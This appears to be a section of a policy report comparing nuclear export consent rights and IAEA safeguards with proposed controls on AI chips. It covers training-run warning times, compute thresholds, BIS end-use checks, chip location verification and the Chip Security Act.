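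Training for a barred customer is easier to define, because the operator has a contract with the customer and can usually identify it. But opening an account takes minutes, which leaves little time to intervene. The act is also only loosely connected to danger, since a model that helps people build biological weapons is just as harmful if a permitted customer trained it. It resembles retransfer more than reprocessing. Requiring consent for it makes sense if the supplier mainly wants to slow a rival, which is how Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls since 2022, as limits on what Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models. But that purpose gives little reason to single out training, since a rival also gains from running models.

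The third candidate is moving from serving a model to training one. In form, this is the closest match, because a utility that sends fuel for reprocessing also moves from ordinary use to something more sensitive, but a data center operator only has to load different software onto the same chips. A company might serve users during the day and train at night, and if the supplier had a right to approve each switch, the company would have to request approval every evening. The supplier could instead approve a data center for serving only and treat any training there as a breach. That would be a ban on training, and someone would still have to distinguish training from serving.

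Running a dangerous model at scale is the step closest to the harm, since a model does nothing until someone runs it. It is also the fastest step. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stopping a model at this stage is more like catching a country as it assembles a weapon.

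The use of a model is somewhat easier to notice when it requires a lot of hardware. Running thousands of copies to automate AI research would take a large cluster that its operator could hardly overlook, but one person seeking advice on a pathogen needs very little hardware. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or restricting how people run models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

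### How much warning a training run gives

Of the four, a large training run comes closest to reprocessing. How much warning it gives depends on the size of the cluster. The American threshold for remote access is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, equal to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dividing this threshold by eight bits gives 1.5 × 10^18 eight-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of their top speed, or 6 × 10^17 operations a second.

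A run of 10^25 operations then takes 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^17), or about 16.7 million seconds, which is 193 days. A run of 10^26 takes more than five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in their cost estimates, which would cut the 193 days to 154. Training entirely in 16-bit numbers would roughly double the 193 days.

Large developers have far bigger clusters. In January, BIS (2026) set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP on the chips it would consider case by case for sale to China. A chip at that ceiling does about 2.6 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's newer B200 does 4.5 × 10^15. The table gives the training times for 100,000 of each, again at 40 percent utilization.

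| Operations in the run | 758 H100s | 100,000 chips at the January ceiling | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 19 days | 2.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10^25 | 193 days | 26 hours | 15 hours |
| 10^26 | 5.3 years | 11 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 | 53 years | 110 days | 64 days |

At the American threshold, a run of 10^25 operations would give as much warning as low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA estimates would take 3 to 12 months to turn into a weapon. An inspector who visited every quarter would have a good chance of finding the run in progress. On 100,000 B200s, the same run could take less than a day. Even a run of 10^26 operations on those chips would take less time than the IAEA estimates a country with plutonium metal would need to make a weapon. Only the largest runs, around 10^27 operations, would give about as much warning as spent fuel.

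Small clusters therefore give the most warning but are the hardest to notice from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers with at least about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which is more than ten times the size of the cluster in the first column.

Late detection is also worse for AI than for plutonium. A country caught with 80 percent of the plutonium it needs for a bomb still has no bomb. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a developer caught 80 percent of the way through a run may already have a copy nearly as capable as the finished model.

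One reply is that the warning should start earlier, when someone builds the data center. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site at twelve. These times are comparable to the time the IAEA allows for low-enriched uranium. But a new reprocessing plant shows that its owner intends to separate plutonium, while a new data center might only serve chatbots. And if the host state already has a data center with 100,000 chips, its construction gives no further warning.

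Scher and colleagues accept this weakness in their own plan. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end the use of safe AI systems. They prefer to keep the chips and monitor them closely.

### When serving and training look alike

Monitors have to distinguish training from other uses of the chips, and the line has become less clear. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is much the same work as answering customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, and they count these attempts as internal inference, which means running a model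 for the company's own purposes. They also need a separate category for work that serves customers and then feeds back into training. They concede that it is hard to define precisely which work makes models more capable.

Reinforcement learning also makes it easier to spread training over several sites because it requires fewer updates between devices, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). The same paper cites a report that running models took about four times as much computing power as training them, so a developer would have plenty of ordinary service in which to hide training.

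Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in a company's figures to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to cheat. If that error let a company with 100,000 B200s train on 6 percent of them unnoticed, those 6,000 chips would finish a run of 10^25 operations in 11 days.

A better reply is to control the size of the cluster instead of trying to tell the activities apart. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared do this. One would require a license for clusters above 10^17 operations a second and prohibit those above 10^19, while the other would set both limits ten times higher. Counted in eight-bit operations, a cluster at the American threshold would need a license under either. Consent would then be needed to give one user that many connected chips, which is closer to building a reprocessing plant than to running one. BIS chose roughly the same approach for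 Chinese tenants. This approach is easier to enforce, but it covers many harmless services, and the supplier gives up the selectivity that makes nuclear consent tolerable to a host state.

Size limits are less effective against distributed training, because each site may be small enough to need no license. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit or capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of memory. Either change would bring more data centers, and more ordinary businesses, under the supplier's control.

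### Thresholds in a moving field

The most serious objection to any compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and the 758 H100s could train it in 71 days instead of more than five years. At the high end, one year from now they could train it in about a month.

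Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computing power by a factor of seven. A supplier that lowered its threshold on a regular schedule would have been about two years behind.

Developers can also avoid most of the training by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a new purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the computing power needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that used in the original training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The 758 H100s would finish 1 percent of that, or 5 × 10^22 operations, in about 23 hours.

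Another way is to let a smaller model work longer on each question. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. On the small cluster, this would cut the training time from over five years to 19 days. More computation would then be needed to run the model, which existing thresholds don't count. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so developers with modest resources may eventually come close to the leaders whatever the limits.

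Defenders of thresholds have mostly stopped claiming that thresholds are sufficient. Ansari keeps them as a first screen to identify models that deserve closer examination, and wants separate controls on how people run those models. A screen can be useful even if it misses some cases, but if a consent right depended on one, the supplier would have no say over the cases it missed.

Scher and colleagues would go much further and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to hold AI at its present level for decades. But an export license could hardly restrict this research, because it can take place anywhere and much of it needs no exported chips.

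A falling threshold weakens a consent right over known chips less than it weakens a worldwide ban. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that watching chips in a monitored facility does not become fundamentally harder as the threshold falls, although the costs rise because more users can break the rules. Finding small hidden clusters, however, becomes impossible. An origin state with good records would know where most of its exported chips were and could lower the threshold for those. It would have little control over smuggled chips at any threshold.

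It would, however, have to keep its approvals short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development that one side secretly breaks. A cheater who starts immediately needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheater who waits a year needs only 8.6 months, and one who waits two years needs 5.7. A response that takes a year would therefore be just fast enough at the start of the pause but far too slow later.

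By this standard, even a four-year chip license is long. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls 81-fold over four years. If officials considered a training run of 10^26 operations dangerous on the license's first day, a run of about 1.2 × 10^24 could produce the same ability on its last. An operator would still want consent to last as long as its loans.

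## Who checks what the host does

If a Japanese utility reprocessed American-origin fuel without permission, American officials would have little chance of discovering it themselves. They have no general right to enter Japanese plants, and their own records of American material abroad are incomplete. They rely on Japan to report honestly and on IAEA inspectors to detect it if Japan doesn't.

In the 1950s, the United States sent its own inspectors to check the reactors and fuel it had supplied. During the 1960s, it handed that work to the IAEA, one country at a time. Most of its current agreements have only a fallback clause that requires the two governments to arrange equivalent checks if the agency stops inspecting.

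### How the IAEA inspects a plant

Inspection starts with the host government telling the IAEA what nuclear material it has and supplying the design of each plant that handles any. Inspectors check each plant against its design for discrepancies, such as a pipe that isn't on the drawings. The operator keeps a ledger of the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the government uses it to send the IAEA regular reports.

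About once a year, the operator counts or measures all the material on site. The agency compares the result with the ledger and calls any difference "material unaccounted for". At an ordinary power station the difference should be zero, because the fuel arrives and leaves as whole, numbered assemblies.

A reprocessing plant is harder to check because the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes in solution, and nobody can measure it exactly. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, a year's accounts could be off by 80 kilograms without anyone having taken anything. That is ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a weapon.

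Inspectors therefore don't rely on accounts alone. They put seals on containers, doors and hatches. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent it, so inspectors know when to measure the contents again. Cameras over storage pools record the movement of the heavy shielded casks that carry spent fuel. Inspectors also test material with radiation detectors and send samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria.

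How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on how quickly the material could become a weapon. The agency's standard goal is to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. If the figures don't add up and the host can't explain why, the agency's head reports to its Board of Governors, which can refer the state to the UN Security Council. The United States sits on the Board, so it would hear of a serious case.

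A supplier state would not hear from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a breach of its consent rights. IAEA inspectors at a reprocessing plant record how much fuel the plant has dissolved, but they don't check whether the United States agreed to the reprocessing. The IAEA also keeps most of its detailed findings confidential, so a supplier can't use them as evidence.

The supplier benefits indirectly from the IAEA's monitoring. A host that wanted to give the United States a false account of its plutonium would have to give the IAEA a false one too, or risk someone comparing them. Lying to the IAEA is much riskier because it has cameras in the plant, which the supplier does not.

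### The Additional Protocol

These methods work well for material that the host has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In North Korea, the agency analyzed samples and found that the government had probably made more plutonium than it declared. The agency then asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused.

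The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, finalized in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states and Euratom have ratified one. The host has to report more, including its nuclear research and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit places that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines (ore does not legally count as nuclear material). If something looks inconsistent, they can ask to visit a site the host never declared.

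Wider access for inspectors matters for consent rights because a government that wanted to reprocess fuel secretly would probably not do it in a plant monitored by cameras. Ordinary safeguards might show that fuel had gone missing, but inspectors would need the wider access to find where it went.

### The Saudi safeguards agreement

The United States normally presses its partners to accept the Additional Protocol, but it let Saudi Arabia sign a bilateral safeguards agreement instead. Although the agreement is called bilateral, IAEA inspectors would carry it out, and the agency's Board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation begins.

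The agreement applies only to "covered sites", where the joint US-Saudi work takes place. Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the agency a list of these sites, with the use and contents of each building. It must also report its nuclear imports from the United States and supply a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle, then update all of this every year. Inspectors can visit a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and can take environmental samples.

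The notice periods are the same as those in the Additional Protocol, and the Arms Control Association acknowledges that short-notice visits go beyond what Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards require. The agreement would be fairly good if the United States only wanted to know whether anyone was misusing its own exports.

The gaps in inspection are outside the covered sites. In a November 2026 brief urging the Senate to block the deal, the Arms Control Association notes that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, uranium mines and mills, or research sites without nuclear material. They also could not take samples across a wide area to look for traces of secret work. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would consult the agency on how to resolve it, but they have not promised to let inspectors go anywhere else.

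Suppose the United States built an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi engineers used what they learned from it to start a centrifuge workshop in another city. Inspectors would have no routine right to enter the workshop as long as it handled no uranium. Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards still cover all its nuclear material, and the IAEA can request a special inspection under them, but North Korea refused such a request.

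The Trump administration says in its assessment that the agreement gives added confidence against the diversion of material. That is reasonable, but a country can also build a weapons program with material and equipment from elsewhere, which a supplier that checks only its own exports won't see. Every existing check for AI chips has the same limit. American officials might confirm that 10,000 Nvidia chips are where they should be without learning anything about the Chinese chips in the next hall.

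### What American officials can check themselves

No international agency inspects data centers. BIS sends its own officials to do what it calls end-use checks. Before BIS approves a license, they may visit the buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, they may return to see whether the goods are still there.

These visits need the host government's cooperation, which can be slow. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict trade with a company if its government holds up a check for more than 60 days.

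BIS is small for this job. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In the early 2020s it completed a little over 1,000 end-use checks a year, for everything from aircraft parts to machine tools. It may complete more now, since Congress raised its budget for 2026. By comparison, the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors, who make about 3,000 inspections and visits a year.

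Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. If BIS had used all its checks on those, it could have visited each roughly once a year. But the American threshold for remote access is only 758 H100s, which need less than one megawatt. The same estimate puts the number of data centers above a tenth of a megawatt at 10,000 to 30,000, so BIS would need decades to visit them all with the same number of checks per year.

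An officer can also check only some things during a visit. In a Malaysian data center, for example, the officer can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with shipping records, which would catch a buyer that had sent the chips to China. But the officer would need the operator's contracts and usage records to find out who is renting the servers.

### The Data Center Validated End-User program

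BIS's most developed attempt to get that information is the Data Center Validated End-User program, which it introduced in 2024 to approve data centers in advance. An approved data center gets easier shipments and, in exchange, lets the US government see much more of its business than an ordinary buyer does.

According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), applicants must normally list their current and potential customers and describe their security arrangements and network. They must also explain how much computing power each end use needs. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application together.

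Approved data centers report to BIS every six months. The reports can include the chips in stock, when they arrived, how the computing power is being used, and who the customers are. Their operators also agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who look for missing chips and misuse of computing power. As a condition, BIS can cap how much computing power an operator supplies to particular companies or countries.

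The program's reviewers also consider whether the host government has given the United States assurances about safe and secure use, so that government has to talk to the Commerce and State Departments. Few parts of chip control are closer to a nuclear cooperation agreement, but the assurances cover only one company's data centers, and the government doesn't have to open the rest of the country to inspection.

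The main weakness is that operators report only every six months. A developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days, and the operator's report might reach BIS five months later. Six-monthly reports are much more useful for long rentals, such as a Chinese tenant renting 5,000 chips for two years. An operator could still leave that tenant out of its report, but it would risk its approval and might have to explain the omission to visiting officials.

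### Finding a chip by signal delay

Detecting smuggling is simpler, because it only requires knowing where the chips are. The leading proposal is to time their replies. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

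If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the server, because the signal can't make the round trip faster than light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since network congestion can delay a reply from a chip that hasn't moved.

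*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 review of technical methods, judged this close to ready. It cites an estimate that a few dozen servers worldwide would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Nvidia has since started to use the method commercially. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates chips' location from server data and signal delay, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world.

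Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait where companies have built many large data centers. BIS might care about that difference if it had approved only one site.

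Nvidia also collects information about tenants. It now asks neoclouds for their customer lists and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). While chips are scarce, this probably gets Nvidia better answers than a government questionnaire would. But Nvidia profits from selling to these companies, and people in the nuclear trade would not leave inspections to the firm that sold the uranium.

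### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspecting the facility, having the company attest to where its chips are, or getting a location signal from the chips.

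The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia's announcement two weeks after his interview makes his account easier to believe, at least for a location check as rough as the one the company now uses.

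The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the visits don't have to be random or at short notice. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, has a good point, because even the Saudi agreement provides for visits at 24 hours' notice. However, "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them when it writes the rules. It would have up to a year after the bill became law to do so.

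The bill's fate depends on the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the defense bill, and Beijing called all three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

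On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed, and lawmakers expected to release the final text within days. As of December 5, neither the defense bill nor the Chip Security Act is law.

### Checking what the chips are doing

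Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Tokyo, every check will correctly show that they are in Tokyo. To police tenants or training runs, someone has to inspect the workloads. The table lists the main methods, with readiness ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Method | What a checker could learn | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
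| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Usable now |
| Billing and usage records | How many chips each customer uses, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power metering | Roughly how much computing is going on | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now with a cooperative operator |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
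| Workload attestation | What software a chip is running | Needs research |
| Training records | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Needs research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Whether anyone has opened the hardware | Needs research |

Large training runs use a lot of power at a steady rate. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average. But climate simulations and other scientific work can look much the same on a power meter, and nobody has published how often power readings would mistake other work for training.

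Workload classification adds other signals, such as network traffic and how heavily the chips and their memory are used. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. They did this with honest users, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who try to disguise their workloads.

Even software that is 95 percent accurate can raise mostly false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Each false alarm means asking a business about a customer's private work.

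With workload attestation, the chip itself would report on its work. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can use it to sign a statement about the software it is running, which someone on another continent can verify. In principle, a tenant could prove that a job stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model or the data.

The versions that the April review examined protected only one chip at a time. Nvidia has announced that its Rubin racks will extend the protection to 72 chips, but leading developers train on tens of thousands.

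A developer could also save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and register a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would then rerun a few stretches of the training to see whether each produced the next saved copy. This would be good evidence about a declared training run, but it can't reveal an undeclared one. Researchers still have to make the method efficient and prove that it is secure.

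On-chip metering would count operations directly. H100s already have counters that engineers use for debugging, but they weren't designed to be secure against a hostile owner. The review cites an estimate that a full system would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough new chips had it. Many of the chips now in data centers will reach the end of their working lives during those five and a half to eight years.

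All the methods that rely on the chip have to deal with the fact that the host has the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should aim for what the IAEA gets from its seals. The hardware doesn't have to resist every attack as long as an inspector can tell that someone has interfered with it. Engineers have proposed sealed enclosures with a second processor that monitors the AI chip, but reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. (Similar hardware could let a supplier disable chips remotely, which is a penalty rather than a check.)

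The consent right an origin state wants determines how much of this checking it needs. BIS's remote access rule depends on who the tenant is and how much computing power it gets. The operator's billing records already show the amount, and the operator can investigate who owns the tenant. BIS mostly lacks a dependable way to see those records and the staff to check them. A consent right over training runs would depend on the least mature methods in the table.

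### Finding data centers that nobody declared

Inspectors can apply these methods only in buildings they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification of an international AI agreement into three problems: watching the chips already under supervision, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. If smaller and smaller clusters become dangerous, they expect the first two problems to remain solvable, but not the third.

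Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging. Only three companies make the high-speed memory. A government could follow each chip from the factory to the server if those companies cooperated.

Finding existing chips is harder. Working mostly from public information, the research group Epoch AI traced about 78 percent of the world's advanced AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for just 15 percent, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

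This gap is less serious for ordinary consent rights than it would be for a worldwide ban. The United States would start with records of the chips it had licensed, much as Australia starts with records of the uranium it has shipped. It would mainly miss smuggled chips and chips whose sale never required a license.

### An IAEA for AI

Many people have proposed an international inspection body for AI, including the UN Secretary-General in 2023. Belfield (2024) gives one of the more detailed versions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, the agency would spread the benefits of the technology and check that nobody develops it unsafely. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on common standards. The agency would then monitor whether companies followed them, at first through published documents and remote checks, and eventually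 by inspecting data centers. Belfield would back the agency with an agreement that allowed only states that met the standards to import chips.

Belfield answers several common criticisms. One is that governments don't agree on the danger of AI the way they agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield replies that the major governments already see advanced AI as a security problem and that testing models will provide better evidence. Another criticism is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that although a finished model is intangible, training a leading one takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which inspectors can see. Belfield admits that this reply would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much computing power.

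The third criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says most assessments find it very successful at setting standards and detecting violations, and points out that its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, with its powers growing from there.

Even a successful agency of this kind would do little to enforce American consent rights. Like the IAEA, it would check compliance with standards its members shared, not whether a Tokyo operator had American permission to rent chips to a Chinese company. The IAEA's work helps the United States because nearly every government wants to keep plutonium out of new weapons programs. China has no interest in limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, so it would be unlikely to help an agency look for violations.

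Any inspectorate would also face the objection that data centers hold valuable secrets, including customers' data and the weights of unpublished models. Companies that enrich uranium guard their centrifuge designs too, partly because a country could use them to make bomb material. In the early 1980s, those companies' governments and the IAEA agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice while the operators keep sensitive details out of view. Data center inspectors could similarly count chips and read meters without seeing any customer's files. Verifying a training run would require more access, so researchers want attestation methods that confirm one fact and reveal nothing else.

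Host states also worry about espionage. The fear is reasonable, since American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping. Chip tracking raises the same suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip the company sold in China, contained a "backdoor". The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

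A common argument for international inspection is that states can trust an international agency more easily than a rival's officials. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and a new agency could let hosts examine its equipment before installing it. These safeguards might reassure a host such as Malaysia, but the United States would also have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into its own AI data centers, and it has more of them than any other country.

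Cost is the easiest of the three objections to answer, at least for large sites. The IAEA spends less than €200 million a year on safeguards worldwide. At about $35,000 each, 100,000 B200 chips cost $3.5 billion, so a year of nuclear safeguards costs well under a tenth as much as the chips for one large AI data center. The number of large sites is also manageable. The IAEA already covers about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, close to the upper estimate for data centers above 10 megawatts. But visiting every cluster at or above the American threshold could add thousands more sites.

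## Why a host state would accept such terms

Most of these checks need permission from someone in the host country. A Malaysian data center operator can choose to show American officials its billing records, but only the Malaysian government could give those officials a right to inspect all the other data centers in the country. The host government makes such promises itself in a 123 agreement, while a chip license binds only companies.

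### What a government's promise adds

A government can bind everyone on its territory. Japan's promise not to reprocess American fuel without consent covers every Japanese utility, including any founded after it signed, and Japan enforces it with its own licensing laws, inspectors and courts. BIS can write an equally strict condition into a Malaysian operator's license, but a competitor that bought smuggled chips hasn't agreed to that condition, and the Malaysian police have no duty to enforce American licenses.

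A Japanese utility that reprocessed fuel without consent would put Japan itself in breach, but if a Malaysian company breaks a condition of its chip license, the Malaysian government has done nothing wrong. That government may well see the American response as an attack on a local business.

Licenses have advantages for the origin state too. The United States can change them quickly and can cut off one company without starting a dispute with the company's government. A formal agreement is more attractive to the host because it also binds the supplier.

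### Whose law applies in a Tokyo data center

Under international law, a state can normally regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Neither principle explains why BIS may tell a Japanese company which customers it can serve in Tokyo. The United States instead bases its claim to jurisdiction on the US technology in the chips. Defenders of this claim add that a state may protect itself against serious threats from abroad, and that buyers know the conditions when they buy. Critics answer that goods have no nationality and that conditions can bind only those who accepted them.

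The two sides tested these arguments in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan tried to stop the Soviet Union from building a gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June he extended U.S. export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licenses. The European Community protested that this violated international law. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American manufacturer, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the United States responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. A Dutch court also ordered another American-owned company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the U.S. controls. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

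Nobody settled the legal question. The companies faced conflicting orders from two governments, and the United States could hurt them only to the extent that they needed American supplies. The foreign direct product rule works today for much the same reason, since few data center operators can do without Nvidia. The November 2026 rule on remote access raises the dispute more sharply, because it can bind an operator that bought its chips without a license and never accepted any conditions. If Japan objected, it could do what France did and order the operator to honor its contract with a Chinese tenant.

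A host government can agree to restrictions that another state couldn't impose on it, so its consent removes most of this problem, but only for the restrictions written into the agreement it signs.

### What the United States offered in the nuclear trade

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries, under a policy called Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied research reactors, training and fuel, and the buyers promised to use them peacefully and let inspectors in. For about two decades, a Western country that wanted enriched uranium for power reactors had almost nowhere else to buy it. In 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain to all countries without nuclear weapons. Those that joined agreed not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections, and the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear energy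 and to help developing it.

This bargain works best at the beginning. A country planning its first reactor needs the supplier's technology and has no plutonium yet, so it gives up little by accepting a veto on reprocessing. Twenty years later, the same country may have its own fuel industry and a large stock of spent fuel. The supplier then has much less to offer, which makes it harder to change the terms.

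### Europe's eighteen years without a consent right

The 1958 and 1960 agreements between the United States and Euratom gave the United States no right to approve reprocessing inside the Community. The 1978 law made such a right a condition of American nuclear exports, and the U.S. Code required the President to "vigorously seek" the new terms in existing agreements. Congress exempted Euratom from the condition for two years if it agreed to talks, and allowed the President to extend the exemption by a year at a time.

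The talks made no progress for more than a decade. President Carter signed the first extension in 1980, and his three successors continued the practice. Each time, the President had to find, and tell Congress, that enforcing its nonproliferation condition by ending the trade would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals. Reagan (1986) argued that a cutoff would end any chance of progress in the talks and damage the wider relationship with Europe. Clinton (1995) gave the same reasons in almost the same words. Clinton's order of March 1995 lists fifteen earlier extensions and adds a last one, to the end of that year, when the 1960 agreement would expire.

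The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) describes the European position. European governments and companies feared that the United States would use consent rights unpredictably, making it impossible to plan a nuclear industry around them. Europe already held about 341 tonnes of plutonium, of which roughly 31 percent, or 106 tonnes, was US-obligated. A new veto could have disrupted business already under way.

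Europe needed the United States much less than it once had. The European Commission thought a short gap between agreements would do little serious damage, because European companies were buying less from America and had already received most of the foreign spent fuel they expected to reprocess. But in a gap of many years, European companies could lose up to 10 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in reprocessing and other fuel business, partly because they would be unable to receive American-origin fuel from Japan and Switzerland. American companies might lose a similar amount.

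Formal negotiations began in March 1992 and took fifteen sessions. Early in 1994 the Commission asked for an exemption from the 1978 requirements. Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused that June but promised to be flexible, so the negotiators turned to advance consent.

The resulting agreement took effect in April 1996. Europe could freely enrich uranium to less than 20 percent, and could reprocess American-origin fuel under a standing consent at the plants it listed. The United States could suspend this consent only with objective evidence that Europe had fundamentally breached the nonproliferation regime, or in response to a serious and direct threat to safeguards or security at a plant. It could not do so to gain a commercial advantage or because it disliked Europe's choice of fuel cycle. Even after a suspension, Europe would keep its old rights over a quantity of material equal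 to what it had held when the agreement took effect.

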